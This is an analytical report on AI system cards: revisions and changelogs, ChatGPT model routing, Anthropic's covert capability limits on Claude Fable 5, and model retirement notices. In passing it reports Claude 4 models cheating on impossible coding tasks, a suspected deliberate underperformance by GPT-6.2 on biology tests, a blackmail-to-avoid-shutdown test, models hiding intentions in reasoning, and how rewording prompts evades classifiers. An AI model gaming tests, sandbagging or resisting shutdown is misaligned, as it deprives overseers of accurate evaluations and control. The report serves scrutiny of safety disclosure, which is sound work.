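### When earlier statements may no longer apply

Each of these documents depends on an older one. Readers of the Opus 4.1 addendum need the Claude 4 card for the methods and outside assessments, and readers of the o3-pro note need the o3 card for everything. Readers can rely on the older card only if they know which parts are still true.

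Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, measured how often this link breaks. They studied what developers disclose about pretraining, the stage that produces the base model, for 41 releases from 17 families of models that anyone can download. They checked each release against 24 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the developer described how it acquired its data or how much computing it used. They credited a release with information from an earlier report only if the developer had explicitly stated that the information still applied.

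They then compared each release with the previous one in the same family, making 24 comparisons. The number of criteria met fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. In total, releases lost credit for a criterion 38 times and gained it 28 times.

DeepSeek's first three releases in the study each met six of the 24 criteria. The next three met five, four and, for V4-Flash, three. DeepSeek therefore explained less over time about how it built its base models, even though it kept naming and dating its updates.

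Developers can also disclose less about some subjects even when the total number of criteria they meet stays the same. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two models from an unusually open project, each met 17 criteria. For OLMo 3, the developers began to disclose enough about web crawling, subject matter and hardware, but no longer disclosed enough about the computing used in the final training, who supplied it, or which other models they relied on.

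A developer may leave out details about a new model that it disclosed for an earlier one. Meta named the data sources for Llama 1 and gave the proportion drawn from each, but it gave no equivalent list for Llama 2 or Llama 3.1. A researcher can look up whether Llama 1 was trained on a particular source, but can't tell whether Meta kept that source, dropped it or changed its share for Llama 3.1.

In this study, Islam and Zaman counted a loss even when a developer kept the same method but did not mention it again, so a loss does not necessarily mean that the developer withdrew a document or changed its practice. Their figures measure what readers can establish, not how much the models changed. They used ChatGPT for a first round of coding and then checked every item themselves, but the second checker could see the first one's decisions, so the study has no independent measure of reliability.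 It also compares separate releases, often with new base models, and provides no direct evidence about updates to ChatGPT or Claude.

The remedy they recommend would also work for those updates. Each release would come with a short record of which earlier descriptions still apply, which have changed, and where to find the evidence. Anthropic came close in the Opus 4.1 addendum, where it listed much of what it had skipped and said that the earlier outside assessments were still relevant.

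Such a record would not prove that the earlier statements are still accurate. OpenAI's pointer to the o3 card would earn credit under Islam and Zaman's rule because it explicitly connects the new model to the old document, but only a test can show whether o3's safety results hold for a model that thinks longer.

### Which version of GPT-6.2 the scores describe

A system card can leave readers unsure even about the model it was written for, because developers often keep changing a model while they test it.

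OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. It disclosed in the card's highlights, which Mowshowitz quoted, that both models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). In response, OpenAI had adjusted the models' "refusal boundaries", the line between what they answer and what they decline, for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz approved of the plain admission and described the problem as partly mitigated.

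The admission is useful because a company could have fixed the problem and published only the final scores. But the sentence about the adjustment does not make clear whether OpenAI repeated its other tests afterwards, or whether it changed the weights, the system prompt or a separate classifier. A dated snapshot name would capture only a change in the weights.

The order matters because a stricter model usually does better on some tests and worse on others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an adjustment raised the share of jailbreaks a model resisted from 90% to 95%, and the share of harmless requests it refused from 1% to 3%. A card that combined the new jailbreak score with the old refusal score would show 95% and 1%, a combination that no version of the model achieved.

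If OpenAI ran its capability tests for dangerous knowledge before the adjustment, when the model refused less, the scores may overstate what an ordinary user could get from it, which is an error on the safe side. If it ran the same tests afterwards without turning off refusals, a low score might mean only that the model had declined to answer.

Uncertainty about versions also makes disagreements between testers harder to interpret. OpenAI's biological tests suggested little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but Sequitur Research, an outside group, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. The groups may also have used different questions, or versions with different refusal settings. Readers could check that last possibility if each group reported the version and settings it used.

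Anthropic provided part of this information for one test in the Opus 4.1 addendum. The test simulated a scenario in which the model could avoid being shut down only by blackmailing someone. Anthropic noted that it had run the test on models still in training, which were "extremely similar, but not identical" to the ones it released. A company could add a one-sentence note like this to every table in a card.

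## Corrections and later revisions to published system cards

Companies sometimes change a system card after publishing it. Anthropic lists its edits in a dated changelog at the front of the card, and OpenAI has used a one-line note on its website. Many edits only fix spelling or formatting, but some change a safety claim, and readers who saved the first version may not know about the change.

### Four kinds of revision

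Corrections of typos are the most common and usually the least important. In the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic changed "without or without" to "with or without" in a caption. But it also listed as a typo the phrase "Claude Opus 4's ability", where it had meant Opus 4.5's. That phrase was in the section on a staff survey, which Anthropic had used as evidence that the model could not replace a junior researcher. Most readers could probably tell which model Anthropic meant, but a wrong name can lead readers to attribute a safety finding to the wrong model.

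A company may also add information to a published card. In July 2025 Anthropic added a footnote to its Claude 4 card, apparently the one that links to three posts on X about Claude models drifting into spiritual language. The footnote supported a statement without changing it. A more important addition came on 5 December 2025, when Anthropic added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 card saying that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic called the paragraph a clarification, but it is also a safety claim. Developers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and a model rewarded in training for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to hide them.

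On 8 April, the day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed text that wrongly attributed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The quotation was in a section of anecdotes, so no test result depended on it. The removal was far less serious than deleting a warning or a poor score would be.

Corrections that change a result are the most likely to affect a safety claim, particularly if the company drew a conclusion from the old figure. Anthropic made a correction of this kind to the Claude 4 system card in September 2025.

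### The corrected cheating rates for Claude 4

Anthropic gave its models coding tasks that a hidden bug or missing software made impossible to complete honestly, and counted how often they cheated. It then repeated the test with an instruction not to write code that merely produced the expected answers. The table compares the rates in the May 2025 card with those in the September revision. The last row divides the first rate by the second.

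| | Opus 4, May | Opus 4, September | Sonnet 4, May | Sonnet 4, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating without the instruction | 47% | 51% | 45% | 51% |
| Cheating with the instruction | 5% | 19% | 10% | 7% |
| Reduction | 9.4 times | 2.7 times | 4.5 times | 7.3 times |

Anthropic said in a footnote that it had found an error in the results with the instruction, but did not say what the error was. It attributed the changes in the other rates to a larger sample.

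The correction reversed one of Anthropic's conclusions. In May, Opus 4 had seemed to respond better to the instruction than Sonnet 4, and Anthropic suggested that Opus 4 "may be more steerable". The corrected rates favour Sonnet 4. But Anthropic left the caption under the table unchanged, so it now contradicts the rates above it. The caption still says that the instruction reduced Opus 4's cheating more than ninefold and that Opus 4 did best on this test.

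Anthropic also left unchanged its statement that Opus 4 cheated 67% less on average than an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It did not explain how it calculated this, but averaging the six cheating rates in its full table gives a similar result with the May figures. Those rates add up to 91 percentage points for Opus 4 and 283 for Sonnet 3.7, a reduction of 68%. With the September figures, the Opus 4 total rises to 109 and the reduction shrinks to 61%.

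The corrected figures still support Anthropic's broader claim, because the instruction cut Opus 4's cheating by more than half, while Sonnet 3.7 cheated about 80% of the time with or without it. But a developer who relied on the May card would have expected Opus 4 to cheat on 5% of impossible tasks, when the true rate was nearly 20%.

The corrected rates first appeared in August, in a footnote to Anthropic's addendum for Opus 4.1. Anthropic later copied the footnote into the Claude 4 card almost word for word, including a reference to "the previous Claude 4 system card", which there means an earlier version of the same document. Opus 4.1 cheated 18% of the time when given the instruction, so without the correction, anyone who compared that rate with the old figure of 5% would have thought that cheating had more than tripled.

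### Can a reader rebuild the earlier text?

Readers can sometimes reconstruct a system card's original wording from its changelog alone. Six days after the date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the company replaced "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" in a section on systems that use several copies of a model, and quoted both phrases in the changelog. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.) The edit matters because anyone who repeated the test with a limit of one million tokens might have got a lower score.

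Readers can only partly reconstruct a mistake about training data from the Opus 4.5 changelog. Anthropic had written that the only ARC-AGI-1 puzzles it trained the model on were from the test's public training set. In fact, it had mixed the public training and test puzzles and trained on part of the mixture. A model can do well on puzzles it has seen by remembering them, so scores on the public test set would be weak evidence of reasoning. Anthropic replaced its chart of those scores with results on a "semi-private" set that it had not used in training.

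Readers can work out the false statement from the changelog, but not the scores in the old chart. The entry is also confusing because Anthropic wrote that the old chart showed public test scores, and then that "all reported numbers" came from the semi-private set. Both statements can be true only if the second refers to the revised card.

For other edits, the changelog gives little more than the subject. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic corrected the findings it had reported from Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had assessed the model's welfare (whether it might have experiences or interests that matter morally). Anthropic said it had updated the findings to match the latest version of the group's report, but did not say what it had originally reported. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the correction made the assessment more or less favourable. They also cannot recover the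 misattributed quotation.

A revision to *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic's separate risk report on the same model, bears more clearly on safety. On 10 April, three days after the date on the report, Anthropic changed a passage to "clarify" that red-teamers had tested one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. The changelog does not include the old wording, but it shows that the change left readers with less evidence that the monitoring would withstand an attack. If the earlier passage implied that testers had attacked the whole system, the change corrected a safety claim rather than just clarifying it.

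A card may also need revising because the product has changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June. Within two days, Anthropic had changed a safeguard meant to stop people from using Fable 5 to develop advanced language models, and updated the card to match. The revised safeguard triggers a fallback to an Opus model. Anthropic did not explain in the changelog what the safeguard had done before.

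Anthropic kept some discussion of the old version in the model welfare chapter and labelled it as such. But it deleted a footnote about the alignment of models with the old safeguard, calling it "no longer relevant". The footnote is still relevant to someone studying the model as it was at launch. Anthropic could have kept it with a date, as it did with the welfare discussion.

OpenAI gave readers even less information about its revision of the GPT-5.5 card. It published the card on 23 April 2026 and updated it a day later. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies and other documents, preserved OpenAI's note about the update. OpenAI wrote that it had added information about safeguards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro in the API. The note gives the update's date and subject, which is better than an unannounced edit, but it does not identify the new passages or their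 sections. Readers who have only the revised card therefore cannot tell the new text from the old or check that OpenAI changed nothing else.

### Corrections in other places

Developers sometimes correct a mistake elsewhere and update the original document late or not at all. In its livestream for the GPT-5 launch in August 2025, OpenAI showed a chart on which the bar for a score of 52.8% was taller than the bar for 69.1%. Another chart gave GPT-5 a 50% rate of deception in coding tasks, but the figure in OpenAI's launch post was 16.5%. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, admitted the chart mistake on X and said that the version on the company's blog was correct, but screenshots of the livestream don't include that correction.

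xAI used the Grok 4.1 model card to correct an earlier error. Putting a correction in a newer card makes sense if the company is comparing the new model with the old one, because readers need the right baseline. But people still using the older model have little reason to read the newer card.

Anthropic's Opus 4.1 addendum has the same limitation. Besides the cheating rates, it discloses that the Claude 4 card had shown incorrect scores for the first and fourth of five criteria on a biological weapons test. The test measures whether a model can get around the screening that companies use to catch orders for dangerous DNA, and a model has to meet all five criteria to pass. The two criteria were central to Anthropic's reassurance, because the addendum named them when it said that Opus 4.1 was still far from reliably passing.

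Anthropic printed a corrected chart of the biological results in the addendum but did not describe the error or give the old scores. It also left this correction out of the Claude 4 system card's changelog, even though it added the corrected cheating rates to that card in September.

A news site reported a correction for Claude Sonnet 5 before the model's system card had a changelog. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is dated 30 June. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to Opus model series* (2026), Anthropic sent the site a corrected result on 1 July for BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. The new figure put Sonnet 5 roughly level with the more expensive Opus 4.8.

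Anthropic added a changelog entry about BrowseComp to the card on 10 July. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) describes the entry as concerning instructions for reproducing the evaluation through the public API. Such instructions are useful because they let outsiders check a result. The description does not mention a changed score, so it is unclear whether the card ever contained the figure that Anthropic corrected for the press.

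The launch announcement for Sonnet 5 also has a changelog. On 10 August, Anthropic (2026) recorded there that the introductory price would become permanent, and gave the higher price it had originally planned. Readers who want a full history of what Anthropic said about Sonnet 5 have to follow the card, the announcement and the press.

### Archived copies and automated comparison

Outsiders can detect an unlisted edit only if someone has kept an earlier copy. They can save a document at regular intervals and compute a hash of each copy, a code that will almost certainly differ if even one character has changed. Hashes do not show what changed, but a program can then compare the texts sentence by sentence and mark additions, deletions and modifications.

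ConductAtlas publishes hashes and comparisons of this sort. It saved the Sonnet 5 card on 8 July and again on 14 July, and reported one added sentence, one removed sentence and 251 modified ones. Most of the modifications were to spacing, punctuation and page numbers, and it found no apparent change to the safety findings. It gave the revision's effective date as 14 July, the day it detected the change, but the date in Anthropic's changelog is 10 July.

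A large count like this is a poor measure of how much a company has rewritten. Adding a page at the front of a PDF pushes everything after it back a page, and a program that extracts the text may treat the page numbers as parts of sentences. In the Claude 4 card, the chapter on reward hacking started on page 74 in May and on page 75 in September. Readers also cannot check the figure of 251 on the comparison page, where ConductAtlas (2026) states that it captured both versions as PDFs and that they "cannot be text-compared".

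Web pages are easier to compare but produce a different kind of false alarm. In September 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) flagged a revision to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. The page had lost a repeated heading, and two newer articles had replaced two older ones in a list of suggested reading, but nothing about GPT-5 had changed.

The ConductAtlas alert for the GPT-5.5 card that month was also about links, and its summary was wrong. ConductAtlas reported that OpenAI had removed a link to its article on the Hugging Face breach and had shifted emphasis away from past security incidents. In the service's own comparison, the link is still there, one place further down the list, and a newer article has pushed an older one about data retention off the end. OpenAI had probably just updated a list of recent posts.

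Both alerts also concerned short web pages that link to the full cards. If OpenAI changed a test result in a full card but not the linking page, a program that monitored only the linking page would miss the change. Automated comparison is therefore most useful for showing people where to look. Someone still has to read both versions, and a person who knows the subject may notice a small but important change of wording, as Mowshowitz did with the GPT-6.2 card.

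### How journals handle errors

Scientific journals have long had to correct documents that other people rely on. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors recommends that a journal publish a correction notice as soon as possible that cites the original article and details what has changed. If the journal also posts a corrected version, it should date the changes, keep all earlier versions and note prominently on the electronic ones that a newer version exists. If an honest error changes the direction or significance of the findings, the journal can consider retracting the article and publishing a corrected replacement.

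By that standard, Anthropic handled the Claude 4 cheating rates fairly well but not completely. It dated the revision and gave both the old and new rates for the most important change in the footnote. The May and September versions are both still on its servers, so anyone who has the two addresses can compare them. But the May version has no warning that two figures in its table were wrong, and Anthropic did not update the conclusions in the September version to match the corrected figures. Retracting a long card over one table would have been excessive, but a journal editor would have expected the caption to agree with the numbers.

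Journals can take months to publish a correction, whereas Anthropic corrected the Mythos Preview card in a day. A separate notice for every misspelling in a card of more than 200 pages would make important corrections harder to find. A company could instead put changes to results, safeguards and conclusions at the top of the changelog, with the old and new wording side by side, and link to every earlier version. Anthropic already quotes both wordings for some trivial edits, such as changing "of of" to "of" in the Opus 4.5 card, but it did not do so when it corrected an outside group's findings about Mythos Preview.

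## Disclosing which model answers in ChatGPT and Claude

Even an accurate system card is of little use to people who do not know which model answered them. Since August 2025, a router has often chosen which model answers ChatGPT's users. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, passes certain requests to an older model.

### How the GPT-5 router worked

When GPT-5 launched on 7 August 2025, OpenAI wrote in the system card that a router chose the model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the answer needed tools, and what the user had explicitly asked for. Someone who wrote "think hard about this" could get the slower reasoning model instead of the fast one. OpenAI trained the router on users' manual switches between models, measured correctness, and how often people preferred its responses, a kind of feedback that had misled the company in April.

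A change to the router can make ChatGPT better or worse while every model behind it stays the same. Say the fast model gets 60% of hard questions right and the reasoning model 85% (both figures are made up). If the router sends 80% of hard questions to the reasoning model, ChatGPT as a whole gets 80% of them right:

0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60% = 80%

If a router adjustment halves the share of prompts sent to the reasoning model, the result falls to 70%. Anyone who tested the two models separately would find no change in either.

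Readers could not do this calculation for the real product because OpenAI's descriptions of the router did not give the threshold for choosing the reasoning model, the router's error rate or each model's share of traffic. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists the router's architecture among the things OpenAI did not disclose. OpenAI must have had some relevant figures, since it was training the router on measured correctness. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) presented the router as a convenience that spared users from choosing the "right" model.

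Fortune (2025) reported that many users did not realise GPT-5 was several models, some weaker and cheaper than others. OpenAI's release note probably added to the confusion by calling GPT-5 both "a single auto-switching system" and "a smart, fast model" in one sentence.

### The first week of GPT-5

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed older models from the picker, the menu where users choose a model. According to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025), subscribers to Plus, the cheapest premium plan, were not supposed to keep access to them. Many people asked for GPT-4o back.

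The router also broke on launch day. Sam Altman disclosed this on X on 8 August, writing that the "autoswitcher" had been out of action for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). Presumably hard questions had been going to the fast model, but he did not explain what had happened to them. He added that OpenAI was changing the router's "decision boundary" so that people would get the right model more often, but did not say in which direction the boundary would move or how many people the failure had affected.

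The table shows where OpenAI announced each step.

| Date in August 2025 | Announcement | Where | In the Model Release Notes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | GPT-5 is the new default and switches automatically | Launch article, system card, release notes | Yes |
| 8 | The router failed on 7 August and OpenAI is adjusting it | Altman's post on X | No |
| 8 | Plus users can choose GPT-4o again | Posts on X by Altman and OpenAI | No |
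| 8 | An icon under each answer shows which model wrote it | OpenAI's post on X | No |
| 12 | Users can choose Auto, Fast or Thinking | Altman's post on X | No |

By the time of the last post, OpenAI had returned GPT-4o to the model picker for all paying users and had promised to give notice if it decided to remove the model again, The Decoder reported. In his first post, Altman had said only that OpenAI would "watch usage" while it considered how long to keep older models.

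The Model Release Notes, as they stood a year later, mention that GPT-5 switched automatically and that paying users could select GPT-5 Thinking manually, but omit the router's failure and GPT-4o's removal and return. GPT-4o next appears in the notes in January 2026, when OpenAI announced its retirement.

The icon was the most useful of these changes for users who doubted an answer. They could hover over a circular arrow beneath a response to see which model had produced it, according to *Here are all the GPT-5 updates OpenAI has rolled out since launch* (2025). This also helped them notice when ChatGPT had switched to a mini model. On Plus, the switch now came after 160 messages in three hours because OpenAI had temporarily doubled the limit. In another post that Friday, Altman conceded that not everyone would like the company's trade-offs, "but at least we will explain how we are making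 decisions".

### Sensitive conversations in September 2025

OpenAI did explain its next change to the router in advance, though only in outline. In its blog post of 2 September, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), the company said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Its reason was that reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests and were harder to manipulate.

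OpenAI did not announce the day it began answering some ChatGPT prompts with a model other than the one the user had selected. Users discovered this in late September. lex-au's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* dates the discovery to 27 September and describes prompts going to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. This is one user's investigation, but The Decoder also reported that users had identified a variant with that name.

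Paying customers were especially annoyed. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and called the model picker "UI theater". The article also says that people could not turn the routing off and had no clear way to tell when it happened.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained the system on X, in a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 28 September. OpenAI had begun testing "a new safety routing system", which could switch models mid-chat when the conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". It routed each message separately, and each switch was temporary. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*, Turley also said OpenAI wanted to learn from real-world use before a wider rollout. OpenAI told users about the test after they had found it. By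 Abraham and Bucknall's definition, this began as a silent update, because the blog post had given neither a date nor a named version.

Turley's description was also broader than the blog post's example. Many conversations are emotional without involving acute distress, and if acute distress is rare, even a fairly accurate detector will mostly switch people who are not experiencing it. As a hypothetical example, if 100 of 100,000 messages show acute distress, a detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will switch 1,089 messages to another model. Only 8% of those will come from someone in acute distress. OpenAI did not publish the real rates with the announcement, but false alarms like these may explain why some users accused the company of treating adults like children.

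Turley assured users that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked". This was a weak form of disclosure because people had to suspect a switch before they would think to ask. The answer could also mislead them, since the routing applied to one message at a time. If an emotional message went to the stricter model and the follow-up "Which model is this?" went back to GPT-4o, ChatGPT could truthfully answer "GPT-4o" and leave the user thinking that GPT-4o had written the earlier reply. A label on each answer avoids this problem. OpenAI had promoted one in August, but Turley did not mention it in his statement. OpenAI repeated the "when asked" promise in its release note of 3 October, when it redirected these conversations to an updated GPT-5 Instant.

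### Routing after GPT-5

GPT-5.1, which followed in November, automated more choices. According to Willison, the Instant model could reason before answering some prompts and not others, the Thinking model could vary how much it reasoned, and GPT-5.1 Auto selected between the two. Auto was not available through the API, so outside researchers could run large automated tests on the models but not on the router that most people would use in ChatGPT.

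On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for people on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. They would now get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking. OpenAI announced the change in the ChatGPT release notes and said it was meant to "maximise choice", in the passage quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*. According to the same note, these users could already choose Thinking, so the change gave them no new option. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost-cutting in its headline, which is a more convincing explanation.

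The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* says the removal affected hundreds of millions of people and calls it quiet. OpenAI had at least dated and described the removal in the expected place, which it had not done for the router failure in August. But the company did not say how many questions the router had been sending to the reasoning model, so free users could not judge how much they had lost.

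In 2026 OpenAI was more explicit about some fallbacks. It disclosed in March that GPT-5.4 mini would take over when paying users reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but would not appear in the model picker. In September, OpenAI announced in the ChatGPT release notes that voice conversations on the Plus and Pro plans would no longer switch to a mini model at the limit. It also became more careful about replacing defaults. When GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in May, paying users could keep its predecessor for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

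OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from late October 2026, is the most detailed guide of this kind. A paying user who selects GPT-6 gets GPT-6 Sol at every thinking level from Instant to Extra High, and GPT-6 Astra at the Pro level. This comes close to OpenAI's plan, announced with GPT-5, to combine its fast and reasoning models into one. Thinking time is now the main thing that varies, and it is no easier for users to see.

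The labels still don't always show which model is answering. "Instant" means GPT-6 Sol for those paying users but GPT-5.6 Luna for people on the free and Go plans. The "Latest" option switched to GPT-6 automatically, much as an API alias would, while people who had explicitly chosen GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on it. OpenAI names the fallback model for subscribers on the $200 plan who use up their GPT-6 Pro allowance. For people who reach ordinary thinking limits, it says only that ChatGPT "may continue with another available model".

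OpenAI was similarly vague about a default in its October release notes. It wrote that "some" Plus and Pro users might see GPT-6.1 Terra instead of GPT-6.1 Sol in a preset for ChatGPT Work, its product for longer tasks, but did not say which users or why.

### The hidden restriction in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said classifiers would detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to distil the model. Claude Opus 4.8 would answer those requests instead, and Anthropic said "users will be informed whenever this occurs". It expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions and said harmless requests would sometimes trigger it.

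According to Anthropic's description, quoted by Constellation Research, its apps show a notice explaining the switch and label the response with the name of the model that wrote it. The model picker then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. A user who overlooks the notice and label can therefore get more than one answer from Opus after a single false alarm.

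The 5% figure is an average, and some kinds of work trigger the classifiers far more often. In the system card, Anthropic reported that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, fell back to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 82.7% for Opus 4.8 and 88% for Mythos 5, Anthropic's name for Fable 5 without those safeguards. The fallbacks removed most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 on this test.

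Anthropic had also restricted a fourth subject, requests to help develop frontier language models, for example by building the infrastructure to train them or designing AI chips. It left this restriction out of the launch announcement and described it in a paragraph of the 319-page system card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording of that paragraph, which Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. Instead, Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations with steering vectors, or training a small number of its weights differently.

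A label naming the model would not have helped here, because Fable 5 did write the answer. A user might have spent days looking for a fault in their own code when the real problem was deliberately poor advice. Anthropic nevertheless maintained that "Claude will still respond helpfully to user requests", in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reproduces.

Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations used Claude as much as the average customer, they would account for less than 0.1% of traffic, and the restriction would affect at least 30% of their requests. Organisations that build AI models probably use Claude more than average, which would lower that share.

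Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Making the restriction visible does not answer his objection, which is to the restriction itself. Willison likewise wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

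Anthropic ended the secrecy the next day but kept the restriction. It apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". In its apps, flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, and users would be able to see the switch. According to the revised system card, Anthropic's main API blocks such requests by default and returns a reason, but developers can choose to have another model answer instead. Anthropic did not revise the launch announcement to match the card. A later copy still describes three restricted subjects, although Anthropic had updated another passage on launch day.

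### Disclosure and evasion

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a post on X in which Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguard. "Visible safeguards can be probed", the company wrote, so they have to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

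The argument has some force. If each rewording of a forbidden request has a 10% chance of getting past a classifier, someone who tries 20 rewordings has an 88% chance of at least one success. A visible fallback shows them immediately which attempts failed, whereas if the model's answers are secretly weakened, they must test each of 20 plausible answers to find out whether it is any good.

But Anthropic had published the restriction in its system card, even if few people would read that far. A rival laboratory that studied the card would know to distrust Fable 5 on these subjects and could compare its answers with another model's. The secrecy worked best against people who had not read the card, including those whose harmless requests the classifier had flagged by mistake. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, because outsiders might otherwise never have detected an intervention in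 0.03% of traffic.

Anthropic was already using visible fallbacks for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a successful evasion could do more direct harm. It reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak (a method that works across many requests), although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. That suggests a safeguard can withstand some probing. But the safeguards applied broadly, and Fable 5 initially passed most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false positives as it refined its classifiers.

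Evasion is less of a concern for ChatGPT's distress routing, because most people in distress are not trying to defeat a safeguard. Some users who are attached to a particular model might learn to avoid the words that trigger a switch, which would be a reason to keep the exact triggers private. OpenAI could still label each switched answer and publish how often switches occur and how often they are mistaken. For routing that only decides how much computing to use on a question, there is hardly any safety reason for secrecy, and OpenAI itself published a phrase that steers the router towards the reasoning model.

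A company can also narrow a visible safeguard after launch. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, falls back to another model on cybersecurity requests less often than Fable 5 does, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Anthropic adjusted its safety interventions again with Fable 5.1 in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Such adjustments are meant to reduce false alarms, which users can report if they see a notice each time the model falls back.

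## Notices that a model will be retired

Retirement is permanent, whereas users can often switch back after a router or a safety rule changes their model. The length of the notice therefore determines how long people have to find and test a substitute.

### From release to shutdown

OpenAI's API documentation lists each model as active, deprecated or shut down. An active model has no announced shutdown date, a deprecated model has one but still works, and a shut-down model no longer accepts requests. Anthropic adds a "legacy" stage for models it no longer updates and may deprecate later. Once it deprecates a model, new customers cannot start using it, but existing customers can continue until the retirement date. Microsoft, which sells other companies' models through its Azure cloud service, also has a preview stage, during which even a model's weights can change.

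Companies use the word "deprecation" differently. In GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) and Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for April 2026*, the "deprecation date" is the last day the model works. At OpenAI, deprecation begins on the day the company announces it.

When OpenAI plans to retire a model, it emails customers who are using it a notice with the shutdown date and a suggested replacement, and adds the notice to a public list. In *Deprecation notice*, a forum user copied one of these emails, along with a correction that text-embedding-3-small was not being deprecated. That model converts text into numbers for searching, and numbers from different models are not comparable, so a customer who believed a mistaken notice might have reprocessed a whole archive unnecessarily.

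OpenAI has also made its list of model retirements clearer. In August 2026, the list gave a December shutdown date for the snapshot gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 but didn't mention the alias gpt-5-mini. A customer had asked about this ambiguity on OpenAI's forum. By November, the list included both names.

### The written policies

The table covers customers who use models through an API or a cloud service. The rows for Google and Amazon are based on their public documentation from around the end of 2025, and the terms may have changed since.

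| Company | Minimum notice for general models | Preview models | Overlap between old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 months for specialised and image models | Can be as short as 2 weeks | Old model works until shutdown; some customers can pay for dedicated capacity afterwards |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | No separate period given | Existing customers keep the old model until retirement |
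| Microsoft Azure | 60 days; models stay available for at least 12 months | Retire no sooner than 90 to 120 days after launch | Existing customers may get 6 months beyond the first 12 |
| Google (Gemini API) | No fixed minimum; Google lists earliest possible shutdown dates | 2 weeks | Old model works until shutdown |
| Amazon Bedrock | 6 months; models stay available for at least 12 months | No separate period given | Old model works until its end-of-life date |

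Anthropic, in *Model deprecations*, and Microsoft promise the shortest fixed notice for general models. Anthropic gave customers 60 days' notice for Claude 3 Haiku, from 19 February to 20 April 2026.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but it has not always given that much. On 14 October 2026 it announced that the remaining snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and their mini versions, would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gives no such reason in its list of retirements. In April it had given six months' notice for an older GPT-4o snapshot.

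OpenAI also shortened the minimum notice period for image models. In August, its policy set a three-month minimum only for specialised variants, such as chat and coding versions. By mid-November OpenAI had added image models to that category, and on 10 November it announced gpt-image-2's retirement with three months' notice.

### What the notices leave out

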